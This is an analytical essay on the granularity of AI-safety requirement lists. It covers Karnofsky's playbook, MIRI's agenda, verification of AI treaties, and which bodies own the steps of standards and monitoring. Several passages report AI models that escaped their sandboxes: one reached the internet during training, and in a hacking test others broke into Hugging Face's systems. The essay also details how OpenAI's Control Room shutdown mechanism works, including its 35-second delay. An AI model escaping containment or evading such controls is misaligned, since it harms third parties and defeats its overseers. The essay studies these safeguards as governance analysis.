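# How finely to divide a list of what a safe AI transition requires

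## What requirement lists are and how their granularity is measured

The AI transition is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, and society adapts. During this period, people could lose control of AI systems, terrorists could use them to make weapons, great powers could go to war over them, or a small group could use them to entrench its power permanently. Researchers, companies and policy organisations have tried to write down in advance what it would take to get through the transition. A requirement is something an author says people must do, build or know for the transition to go well. A requirement list is a published set of requirements, whether its items are goals, interventions, actions or research questions.

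Requirement lists vary widely in size. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (Karnofsky, 2023) discusses four broad categories of intervention, while *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) catalogues about 400 research questions. A list's granularity is how finely it divides its subject. A coarse list has a few broad items and is easy to remember, but one of those items may hide work that nobody has taken on. Dividing the list into many narrow items makes such work visible, though readers can lose track of which items matter most.

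### Why authors start from a good outcome

Some authors identify what a safe AI transition requires by working backward from success. They describe a future in which things went well, ask what had to be true shortly before, and keep asking until they reach things that people could do now. They use this method because a list of remedies for possible failures may still not add up to a safe future. Such a list is easier to start, since failure is easier to describe than success and each failure, such as the theft of a powerful model or a company's release of a system it does not understand, suggests its own remedy.

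Hobbhahn, Räuker and colleagues sketched six ways the transition could succeed and listed catalysts for each. In one, the United States and China recognise a shared interest and agree to restrict advanced AI. For this sketch they listed international treaties, monitoring of compute (the chips and processing time that AI uses) and help for diplomats. In another, alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) turns out to be much easier than expected, and the only catalyst they listed was fast technical progress. The requirements depend on which good outcome an author picks, so two careful authors can publish quite different lists without either being mistaken.

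Hobbhahn and colleagues also quoted Karnofsky's earlier remark that there was "a big vacuum" where well-thought-through visions of a realistic best case should be. Scott Alexander made the same complaint about politicians in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. When a politician proposes a ban on data centres or a job retraining programme, Alexander wants readers to ask whether that person has any picture of the eventual outcome.

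### Steps and owners

A step is a piece of work that somebody must complete to meet a broader requirement. The word is relative, since one author's step can be another author's whole requirement.

An owner is a named person or body that has accepted responsibility for completing a step and has the means to do so. If a think tank nominates a government agency for a step, the agency does not own it until it has agreed to do it and has the staff and money it needs. An unowned step is a necessary step that has no owner, even if people work on related matters. Such work can make it look as though every step has an owner.

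A strategic ranking orders items by how much completing each would improve the outcome. Most lists are instead ordered by subject or date.

### Four things that "fine" can mean

Someone who calls a list fine-grained may be talking about its count, its breadth, its depth or its distance from work.

Count, the number of items, is the easiest to measure, though it depends on what one treats as an item. *The Checklist* (Bowman, 2024) sets out goals for Anthropic or a similar AI developer under 25 headings, some of which cover more than one job.

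An item's breadth is how much of the subject it covers. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, made 23 recommendations about AI systems that do AI research. One is that Congress should give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal agency that tests AI, at least $84 million a year. Another is that Congress should ensure the country has enough electrical capacity to sustain its lead in AI. Each counts as one recommendation, although the second covers power stations, transmission lines and years of construction, which is far more than a single budget line.

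Depth is the number of levels in a list. IFP sorted its 23 recommendations into seven areas, so its list has two levels. Other authors break an item into sub-goals and the sub-goals into tasks.

Distance is how much someone would still have to decide before starting work on an item. A table of contents doesn't show it, and it is probably what matters most to someone looking for an item to work on.

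These four can diverge, and the list of 400 questions is the clearest example. Barnett and Scher wrote that many of their questions are still "one or two steps removed" from well-scoped research projects, and they tagged some as not concrete enough to be projects at all. One question they thought especially important concerns trends in the cost of inference, which means running a model that someone has already trained. An analyst with price data could start on it immediately. Another, also counted as a single item, covers both the detailed design of an "Off Switch" and how the world is to build it. "Off Switch" is their term for the technical, legal and institutional means of shutting down dangerous AI projects worldwide.

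A short list can also be concrete enough to act on. AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* lists only two items under verification, and people have already started work on part of one of them.

Distance affects how easy it is to find owners, because an organisation can hardly accept responsibility for a step that nobody has described yet. A list may therefore grow from 4 items to 400 without owners becoming any easier to find.

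### One requirement, followed down

Many lists include an agreement between states to limit AI development, with a way for each state to check that the others comply. The coarsest version of this requirement is a phrase. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race to superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, goes further and provides the full text of an example treaty. A treaty can set the limits and the duties of inspection, but someone must still build the systems that would detect violations.

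Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divided that machinery into two goals with two sub-goals each. The first goal is to confirm that the large-scale computing a state declares follows the rules:

- the declared models and their outputs came about in the way the state claims;
- the results of safety tests are genuine, or more generally the declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules demand.

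The second goal is to confirm that there is no undeclared computing:

- the state has accounted for all the work done in its known data centres;
- nobody has hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that could serve for violations.

How soon these sub-goals can be met depends on how hard inspectors expect a state to try to evade inspection. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by a scientific advisory board, lists the amount, use and location of compute among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. Baker and colleagues considered a state determined to conceal what it is doing, and expected it to evade the hardware methods until research has advanced considerably. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, estimates that checks on data centres will be feasible within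 a few years, given a serious effort to build and install the equipment. These estimates are compatible because counting the chips an honest state declares is much easier than detecting those a dishonest state hides.

The level below the sub-goals consists of claims narrow enough for an engineer to work on. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives the example of a claim that a given set of chips is running only inference, not training. Chips under that restriction can serve existing models but cannot produce a stronger one. Baker and colleagues suggested checking what a set of chips is doing with network taps, which intercept the data passing between chips. Their list of open problems includes designing and manufacturing suitable taps, or finding existing ones that would work. The capacity to refit data centres for inference only, which the AI Futures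 Project reports as partly in progress, also belongs at this level.

Someone could start this work. IFP recommends that CAISI lead a verification consortium jointly with industry, and that the consortium coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. However, both the consortium and CAISI's role in it are only recommendations. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put CAISI's annual budget at $15 million, less than a fifth of what IFP thinks it needs. The recommendation to build the data centre also has no date.

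Only the diplomatic side offers a task with a date. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), published on 16 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Washington and Beijing would use that week's Asia-Pacific summit to work out how to share tests for advanced AI and warn each other about safety problems. The tests bear on the sub-goal about genuine results, since two governments can hardly confirm a result if they do not recognise the same test. Although this task has a named official and a particular week, it is much vaguer than building a network tap.

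Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed an emergency mechanism in September, but VOA reported in mid-November that it was not yet operational. Lee and Hedlin pointed to a further, more basic gap in the warning system: the leading AI companies in the two countries do not currently give governments the information that such a channel would carry. No US federal law or regulation specifically requires them to report safety incidents to the government, and bills that would have done so stalled in Congress. This reporting is a necessary step, but on this account no one is responsible for it, even though two senior officials are involved with the channel that depends on it.

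### Lists that need every item, and lists where any item helps

A step that nobody owns does more harm in an all-needed list, where the failure of one item defeats the plan, than in an any-helps list, where each item improves the odds by itself.

The three-pillars model is a slightly softened example of the all-needed kind. It assumes that if humanity builds and deploys an unaligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human abilities), the AGI will almost certainly kill everyone. Avoiding that takes success in technical alignment research, safety-conscious decisions about deployment, and coordination between those who could deploy. In the model, survival requires a total of 100 points across the three pillars, which could be split 33, 33 and 34 or 90, 5 and 5. The pillars can therefore partly substitute for one another, but each generally needs at least a little progress.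 For example, even a cheap and simple alignment technique is useless if the leading developers do not adopt it.

In one of the model's illustrations, the US government dominates AI, can detect anyone else who is building an AGI, and stops them. Then a new president, who believes that an AI will be safe if people are nice to it during training, takes office and orders a compliant laboratory to deploy one. This ends in disaster despite decent results on research and coordination.

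Suppose a plan needs three items, each with an independent 70 per cent chance of success. The plan's chance of success is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. Raising one item to 80 per cent lifts the total to about 39 per cent. These totals are too low for the three pillars themselves, since a world competent enough to manage one would probably do better on the others. But even if the items are not independent, improving one does not help the plan if another has no chance because no one is working on it.

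The starting assumption is open to dispute. If people can keep the first generation or two of AGI under control, those systems might help with alignment research or give convincing demonstrations of danger, but they might also do damage that weakens the response. All three pillars would still be needed eventually, but the deadline would be later and there would be time to repair early failures. Karnofsky thought the odds of avoiding disaster by default were high enough that he preferred an any-helps list, a "playbook" of measures that each help even if people neglect the rest.

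A single document can contain both kinds. The four sub-goals of Baker and colleagues are all-needed, because a gap in any one of them gives a state a loophole. To meet those sub-goals they proposed six layers of verification, such as security features inside chips, network taps and whistleblower programmes. These layers are any-helps, since they held that any one of them, fully implemented, could verify compliance alone. Omitting a layer therefore only reduces redundancy, whereas omitting a sub-goal could make the treaty fail. Completeness matters most in an all-needed list, which favours finer division. In an any-helps list an omission is a lost opportunity, and it matters more to put the best opportunities first.

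The main lists differ in scope and are counted in different units. Bowman's 25 goals are for one company and IFP's 23 recommendations are mostly for the US government, so the similar totals do not mean the two lists are equally fine-grained.

| List | Author | Date | Number of items | Type of item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* | Karnofsky | June 2023 | 4 | Intervention categories |
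| *The Checklist* | Bowman | September 2024 | 25 | Goals |
| *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* | Barnett and Scher | May 2025 | About 400 | Research questions |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Baker and colleagues | July 2025 | 4 | Verification sub-goals |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | AI Futures Project | July 2026 | 1, with 17 supplements | Dated scenario |
| Report on automated AI research | IFP | August 2026 | 23 | Policy recommendations |

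## Short lists and the steps they leave without an owner

The main example of a short list is the playbook by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It lists four kinds of intervention against misaligned AI: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful and careful AI project, and information security.

Karnofsky avoided the word "plan" because he did not think AI risk was like starting a company, where nothing happens unless someone acts. He saw a reasonable chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the research fields devoted to the problem barely grew and produced no surprising insights, and he looked for measures that would improve that chance.

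### What a small or a large success would do

For each item, Karnofsky described what a small improvement would achieve, and what a large success would achieve even if the other three were going badly.

In alignment research, a modest advance might let developers check an AI's work so accurately during training that it has few chances to score well by deceiving them. Karnofsky thought that early, roughly human-level systems might well be safe under those conditions. A single convincing demonstration of an AI that only pretends to behave well would also strengthen the case for standards. A large success would be a technique that is cheap enough for any company to adopt and still works on systems far more capable than people. Safe AIs could then heavily outnumber unsafe ones.

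Karnofsky imagined a rough, voluntary rule for standards and monitoring. If an AI seems able to copy itself and survive on the internet without help, its developer may not deploy it or train a much larger one until outside experts have tried to break the company's security and the company has explained publicly why it believes the AI is aligned. Several leading companies sign up, and those that refuse have more trouble attracting staff and customers. Companies could game the rule, or drop it as long as they said so, but Karnofsky thought it would still make careless expansion more troublesome and safety research more attractive. In the large success, the voluntary rule creates a profession of evaluators and auditors. Governments then hire them and turn their methods into law, and the United States or others impose the rules abroad, by means ranging from threats of sanctions to cyberwarfare.

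A careful AI company could fund safety research from its profits, work out practices for rivals to copy, and give safety-minded people experience and influence. With a lead of several months over everyone else, it could run huge numbers of AI systems on alignment research. Karnofsky considered starting or supporting such a company the item most likely to backfire, because an AI company can do enormous harm and outsiders can't easily tell whether its leaders will put safety first. He disclosed that his wife is the president of Anthropic and owns significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

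He thought a handful of excellent information security specialists could make stealing a powerful model difficult and unreliable, even for a state. If each attempt took months, that delay alone could make a huge difference. He could suggest little as a large success in this area beyond an environment secure enough to contain a misaligned AI much more capable than people, which he admitted was far-fetched.

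Karnofsky concluded that this was about as much of a plan as anyone needed for now. People could try several of the interventions, do more of whatever worked, and choose between them mainly by what suited their skills.

### The case for short lists

A short list is less likely than a detailed one to be made obsolete by events. One commenter on the playbook argued in 2023 that regulators should concentrate on how companies deploy AI and leave training alone, because a model spends almost all of its training predicting fixed text, with no opportunity to act. The commenter did think that cybersecurity rules for training would probably make sense at some point. On 20 September 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a model that OpenAI was still training exploited a fault in the company's network settings and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its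 most capable models for 11 days. A detailed list based on the commenter's view would have put most of its safeguards in the wrong place. Karnofsky's list did not need revising, because its "standards and monitoring" covers training as well as deployment.

A minister or a new employee can also keep all four items in mind and notice if one is getting no attention, which nobody can do with 400 research questions.

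A short list leaves the method to the people who do the work, who usually know more about it than the list's author. Karnofsky mentioned several ways to supervise an AI more accurately during training and did not insist on any of them. Similarly, People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want industry-wide safety standards that leave room for different technical approaches.

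These advantages depend on having time to work out the details later. Karnofsky said in an interview that he would usually rather adapt to problems as they arise than anticipate them. He made an exception for AI because progress could become explosive, taking the world from near-human systems to far more powerful ones in months or years. In that case, a step nobody has identified in advance may not get done in time. His reason for planning ahead is therefore also a reason to identify the steps within each of the four items.

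### A reader's objection: philosophy and wisdom

One reader objected that the playbook omitted a way for things to go wrong. AI might speed up technology more than philosophy, giving humanity new ways to make serious mistakes before anyone has the wisdom to avoid them. The problem could arise even if the first human-level systems are aligned. If those systems are much better at making AI more capable than at keeping it aligned or helping people coordinate, the next generation may be unsafe. The reader proposed adding research to improve the philosophical abilities of AI systems.

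Another commenter, only partly persuaded, argued that people fight mainly because they believe they are competing for limited resources, and that the remedy is to find bargains that benefit both sides. The reader answered that many wars are at least as much about ideology. Russia is rich in natural resources and had close trade links with Europe, yet it invaded Ukraine. The risk of war over Taiwan has grown since 1980 even though trade has grown too. The commenter conceded that prosperity does not guarantee peace, but still thought Russia might have found war less attractive if opening to the West had made it richer.

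Karnofsky agreed that the concern was a major one. He said he had written about misalignment because his readers cared most about it, and suggested that adapted versions of the same four items could also help with the reader's problem. That is plausible for some of the items, since a careful AI company could choose to work on its models' philosophical abilities. But the reply also shows a weakness of broad items, which can be read to include almost any concern after someone has raised it. "Alignment research" might include work on philosophical ability, yet nobody starting alignment research in 2023 would have learned from the playbook that this work was needed.

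### How a broad item hides its gaps

A missing step is even harder to notice when it is inside an item that everyone agrees is on the list. Suppose a foundation wants to know whether anyone is handling standards and monitoring. It finds companies with safety policies, evaluators with contracts and governments with declarations, so it assumes the whole item is covered and spends its money elsewhere. But these groups may all be doing good work on the same few steps, with nobody working on the others.

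A step without an owner is easy to miss because the item's name covers every part of the work. Someone who tests whether a model can help design a weapon and someone who drafts a treaty are both working on standards and monitoring, and each may assume that the other has dealt with the steps in between. Organisations that announce their work also seldom mention what they have left undone. Psychologists have found a related effect in people who read fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system can fail. The readers tend to overlook missing branches.

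One remedy is to write out the steps and look for the owner of each. For standards and monitoring to achieve the large success that Karnofsky described, people must:

1. set a threshold at which an AI counts as dangerous;
2. build a test that shows whether a model has reached it;
3. give outsiders enough access to run or check the test;
4. decide who judges the result;
5. give someone the authority to stop development or use;
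6. make sure that person or body can actually carry out the stop;
7. reach developers who have not joined the arrangement.

Two agreements from the autumn of 2026 bear on these steps, as do the safety policies of individual companies. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, President Trump signed the first, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. It is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. The second is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. The text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, including France, the United Kingdom, Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Early press reports gave slightly different numbers.

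### Thresholds and tests

OpenAI owns the first step for its own models. Its *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI promised not to deploy a model at the High level until it had sufficiently reduced the risks, and to have safeguards in place during development too for a model at the Critical level. As Fortune (2026) explained, one sign of the Critical level is that a model can devise and carry out an entirely new attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

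The framework is a voluntary commitment, but the EU's AI Act requires leading developers to adopt a policy of this kind. Even with that law, OpenAI does not use the same definition of danger across its own policies. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to show how the company meets its legal duties, uses thresholds of computing power to determine what it covers. The Preparedness Framework does not use those thresholds and may define catastrophic risk differently.

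Neither agreement makes anyone responsible for setting a threshold that applies to every developer. Governments and AI companies had intended to define one at the Paris summit of February 2025, but TVC News reported that the summit moved away from that plan. The Paris Call of November 2026 contains no shared risk limits, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Its signatories promised to establish a common framework for evaluation and risk management, and assigned the job to "policy makers, researchers and developers" collectively. They set no date and did not say who would write the first draft. This is much weaker than ownership because every signatory can wait for the others.

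Altman and Brockman have now proposed common thresholds themselves. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one, and the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. This would be a real advance if other companies accepted it, but for now it is one company's suggestion.

The second step, building the test, follows the same pattern. In 2025, OpenAI described a growing set of automated evaluations, along with slower expert studies, so it owns this step for its own models. For a common test, Altman and Brockman favour starting from perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and combining it with other evaluations. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories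 can hardly compare their perplexity scores, and that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published scores for its own models, but it calculated them with internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

Perplexity also measures general ability, not danger. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in how likely they are to deceive their developers, so somebody would still have to build tests that connect a score to a risk.

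Neither agreement makes anyone responsible for that. The Accord does not specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though the companies agreed to meet regularly and develop standards. The Paris Call's signatories recognised that an existing international network of measurement bodies could help make results comparable, but did not assign it the task. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, calls for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment, which suggests the company does not consider the existing ones strong enough.

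### Access and judgement

Companies have made more visible progress on outside access than on any other step. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, evaluators can receive unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs, and can question OpenAI's researchers. METR will conduct two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

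The details of the agreements matter more than their number. Zvi Mowshowitz examined them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on his blog thezvi. Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomed the arrangement and thought the evaluators were good choices, but argued that it fell short of Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

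This step therefore has an owner at OpenAI, at least for the first phase. Other companies have weaker or less specific duties. Each signatory of the Accord agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. In the Paris Call, developers promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and did not say who decides when it is appropriate.

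The fourth step is to decide who judges the result, and its owner is easy to name. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The Accord extends a similar structure to its other signatories, with an internal team, an external auditor and an independent board committee. External auditors judge whether a company's controls work, but they do not decide whether it may continue.

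An owner may not be impartial. OpenAI's leaders judge the results and also bear the commercial cost of a bad one. In July 2026 Fortune reported that safety experts thought the company might already have passed its own red lines. They were responding to an incident in which OpenAI's models, during a test of their hacking abilities, escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Settling such a disagreement requires a judge both sides accept, and neither agreement provides one. Business Standard noted that the Accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor.

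The judge will also need a standard of evidence. OpenAI wants to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power already use something similar. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and says the company is still writing the framework. By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, though it was still working out what a good safety case should contain.

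### Stopping

The fifth and sixth steps are easy to confuse. The legal authority to stop a training run and the ability to do it might belong to different people, such as a regulator and an engineer.

OpenAI has authority over its own work and has used it. It promised to halt development of any model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused research-cluster work that let its leading models run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each type of work before restoring it. The September pause was a second case. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features that company policies share.

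A company that stops itself can also restart itself, and the delay puts it at a disadvantage. InfoCom reported that OpenAI described the September pause as damaging to its competitive position, and said it had decided to pause without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. An outside authority could impose the same stop on everyone. Neither agreement creates one, though existing law, including the AI Act, may give regulators some of this power. Altman and Brockman left open how anyone would enforce their proposed limits and what governments would do. Courts can also act after the event. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a loss of control. But such a lawsuit is slow, and the sixth step may have to happen within seconds.

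That step has the clearest owner of the seven. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced Control Room, which *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes in some detail. When a researcher starts a job, Control Room gives it an identification number. Each time the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the number is still valid. To stop the job, a monitoring system asks Control Room to cancel the number, and the model then produces no more output for that job. This can take up to 35 seconds, because the software briefly stores Control Room's recent answers to cope with the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, the software refuses every request.

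The design doesn't rely on the code that individual researchers write, because that code changes too often to hold an important safeguard. It also fits the broader approach in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November), which combines isolated environments, alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring at different stages of a model's life.

Developers who signed the Paris Call agreed to have mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. That qualification excludes stolen copies and models that anyone can download. The signatories acknowledged the danger that people will strip the safeguards from downloadable models, but made no specific commitment to address it.

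### Developers outside the arrangement

The last step has no owner in any of these documents. Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. Google and Meta signed the Accord, so the two agreements together include most leading Western developers, although on different terms. Neither includes a Chinese company.

Karnofsky's large success depended on the United States imposing standards on other countries. The current administration has not required such standards even at home. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A binding arrangement with China would also need verification technology that does not yet exist.

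Several organisations do related work but have not taken responsibility for this step. OpenAI has promised to advocate for international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. The 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework also covers how OpenAI would respond if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but that provision does not restrain the rival.

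A small developer outside the rules can undo everyone else's work. In a comment that Karnofsky printed in a footnote, the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that the effective computing power behind AI grows at least fourfold each year. A developer with a sixteenth of the leaders' resources would therefore reach the leaders' current level of danger within two years, since 4 × 4 = 16. Nuclear power was different, because France did not produce so much of it that every industry using a lot of electricity moved there from countries that had rejected it. Shulman concluded that rules that slow only some developers give the world only a little more time to find a more lasting solution.

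| Step | Owner within OpenAI | Owner across the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Set a danger threshold | OpenAI | None found; Paris Call signatories promise a common framework |
| Build a test for it | OpenAI | None found |
| Give outsiders access | OpenAI, for four evaluators | None found; each Accord company is to choose its own auditor |
| Decide who judges | OpenAI's leadership | None found |
| Give authority to stop | OpenAI | None found in either agreement |
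| Carry out the stop | OpenAI, through Control Room | None found; each Paris Call company covers models within its control |
| Reach other developers | None found | None found |

Six of the seven steps have an owner at OpenAI, but none has an owner responsible for the whole industry. Either finding could be reported as the state of standards and monitoring. The left-hand column is close to the small success Karnofsky imagined in 2023, in which several leading companies have accepted imperfect voluntary rules. He expected such rules to do some good, and the pauses at OpenAI suggest that they have. The large success depends on the industry-wide owners missing from the right-hand column.

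### The arithmetic of ownership

Even when most steps have owners, a complete set is unlikely. Suppose that each of the four items in the playbook consists of seven necessary steps, and that each step independently has a 90 per cent chance of having an owner. Then:

- the chance that one particular item has an owner for every step is 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent;
- the chance that all four items do is 0.9²⁸, or about 5 per cent;
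- the chance that at least one of the four does is 1 − (1 − 0.48)⁴, or about 93 per cent.

On average, fewer than three of the 28 steps would have no owner. A survey of the field would show activity on nearly every step, but in 95 cases out of 100 at least one step would have no owner. For an even chance that every step has an owner, each would need about a 97.6 per cent chance of having one.

The 5 per cent figure matters to a reader who thinks all four items are needed, and the 93 per cent figure to one who thinks any of them helps. Karnofsky takes the second view and thinks that one complete item could put the world in a good position. He would see some value even in an item with six owners out of seven. These two readers could agree about every owner and every gap and still disagree about whether the situation is alarming.

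The same choice arises within a single item. A threshold is of little use without a test, as is a verdict nobody can act on, so success comes close to requiring all of these steps. Outside access can help even when evaluators have no power over a company, because publishing an unwelcome finding can embarrass it into changing course. Given the assumptions, the 48 per cent figure is therefore too pessimistic for a small success and about right for a large one.

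A step that has an owner may still not get done. If owners complete their steps 90 per cent of the time, the chance that a given step has an owner who completes it falls to 81 per cent, and the chance of completing a seven-step item falls to 23 per cent.

The figures also depend on how the author divides the item. If someone split each of the seven steps in two and again gave every piece a 90 per cent chance of having an owner, the chance that every piece has one would drop from 48 to 23 per cent, although nothing real had changed. To stay consistent, the chance for each half would have to rise to about 95 per cent. A low total may therefore reflect carelessly chosen probabilities for a long list rather than a real shortage of owners.

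The least realistic assumption is that each step finds an owner independently of the others. The same organisation often takes on several steps, as OpenAI has, and the same political decision can leave several without an owner. Suppose the world is equally likely to be attentive, giving each step a 99 per cent chance of an owner, or inattentive, giving each an 81 per cent chance. The average is 90 per cent, as before, but the totals change considerably. In the extreme case, either every step has an owner or none does.

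| How ownership is related | One item complete | All four complete | At least one complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 48% | 5% | 93% |
| Two equally likely worlds | 58% | 38% | 82% |
| All steps together or none | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Positive correlation helps someone who needs all four items, because the items tend to succeed together, but they also tend to fail together, which makes the other three a less reliable backup for someone who needs only one. The gaps in the right-hand column of the audit seem to be failures of this kind. Most would be easier to fill if major governments decided to set binding rules for AI developers, and most will probably remain if they don't.

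Ownership of different steps can also be negatively correlated. If funders and researchers crowd onto the most visible steps, one step may gain an owner at another's expense. Suppose each of seven steps lacks an owner 10 per cent of the time. In the worst case, no two gaps occur together, so some step lacks an owner 70 per cent of the time and the item is complete only 30 per cent of the time. More enthusiasm for "standards and monitoring" in general may not help then, since new people would probably join the crowded steps unless someone showed them which ones were empty.

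## Long lists and the loss of ranking

Someone looking for steps that nobody is responsible for needs a finely divided list, because each step has its own line. But a person who receives 400 lines must also work out where to start, and the agenda that Barnett and Scher published in May 2025 gives only limited help with that.

They wrote it for the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which spent most of its history on technical alignment research and turned to policy and communications in 2023. They wanted to describe how governments might respond to advanced AI and list the research questions each response raises. They offered the agenda to the US national security community and other researchers because they expected to make progress on only a small part of it themselves.

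### Four futures and their questions

Most of the questions belong to one of four possible futures:

- **Off Switch and Halt.** Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world, then use them to halt the most advanced development, possibly for decades.
- **US National Project.** The US government takes control of domestic AI development and races to superintelligence, hoping for a decisive advantage over every other country.
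- **Light-Touch.** Companies stay in charge and governments intervene little.
- **Threat of Sabotage.** Great powers keep AI weak by threatening to wreck any rival project that goes too far, with methods that range from cyberattacks to the destruction of data centres.

A fifth group covers general trends, such as the cost of running models, that matter in any future. Barnett and Scher rated each of the four futures on how much of each major danger it involves. "Lock-in" here means the world gets stuck with harmful values or a permanent authoritarian regime.

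| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

They think every future except the first carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. They included the other three because these may well happen, and because research could make them a little safer or help the world move from them to a halt.

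So the agenda ranks futures, but that ranking doesn't carry over to the questions, because a crucial question about a bad future can be worth more than a minor question about a good one. One question Barnett and Scher thought especially important is how a US national project could recognise that its own strategy is too dangerous.

### Tags and stars

Barnett and Scher described their questions as only slightly organised. They used four tags:

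- NC, for items that are not concrete enough to be projects;
- GOV, for work that best suits people inside the US government;
- DEV, for work that best suits AI developers;
- F, for work that may only become tractable later, although an early start can help.

An item can have more than one label. "Figure out what is morally good for the universe" is labeled both NC and F. The question of how an AI project could protect its models against a hostile state's best efforts is labeled GOV and DEV.

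A graduate student can use these tags to filter out everything marked NC or GOV, which makes the list shorter but not better ordered. The tags are also only a hint about who owns a question. Barnett and Scher assigned some questions about defusing an international crisis to the government because officials have back-channels that outsiders lack, but no agency has accepted those questions as a result.

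The agenda shows importance mainly by starring items, and Barnett and Scher usually gave a reason for each star. They starred the detailed design of the Off Switch because existing plans lack a concrete goal, and a design would help people see which intermediate goals to work towards. They starred trends in the cost of inference partly because those trends affect how quickly AI could speed up AI research.

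Barnett and Scher also collected the starred questions in a table with 18 rows. It has a column for each of the four futures and one for the group of general questions, and a mark in a column means that an answer would be very or moderately helpful there. The question about trends in the computing power that leading AI systems need is marked in every column, while the one about the design of the Off Switch is marked in only two. Barnett and Scher did not number the rows or say which question they would work on first.

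### One starred question, followed down

One starred question is which computing equipment inspectors would need to monitor after a halt begins. Barnett and Scher want to find the minimum that avoids the risk of somebody building a dangerous system undetected, because monitoring too much would make the scheme expensive and intrusive.

The first sub-question is how much harm the scheme should prevent. It might cover only threats to human survival, or also disasters that would kill millions. The second is which activities count as dangerous. Training a large new model is the obvious candidate, but a developer might also make an existing model dangerous with a little further training, in which case inspectors would have to watch much smaller collections of chips. This second question includes three narrower ones: how much further training can improve a model, how much a model gains from more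 computing power while it runs, and which changes in method, such as models that keep learning while people use them, would alter the answer.

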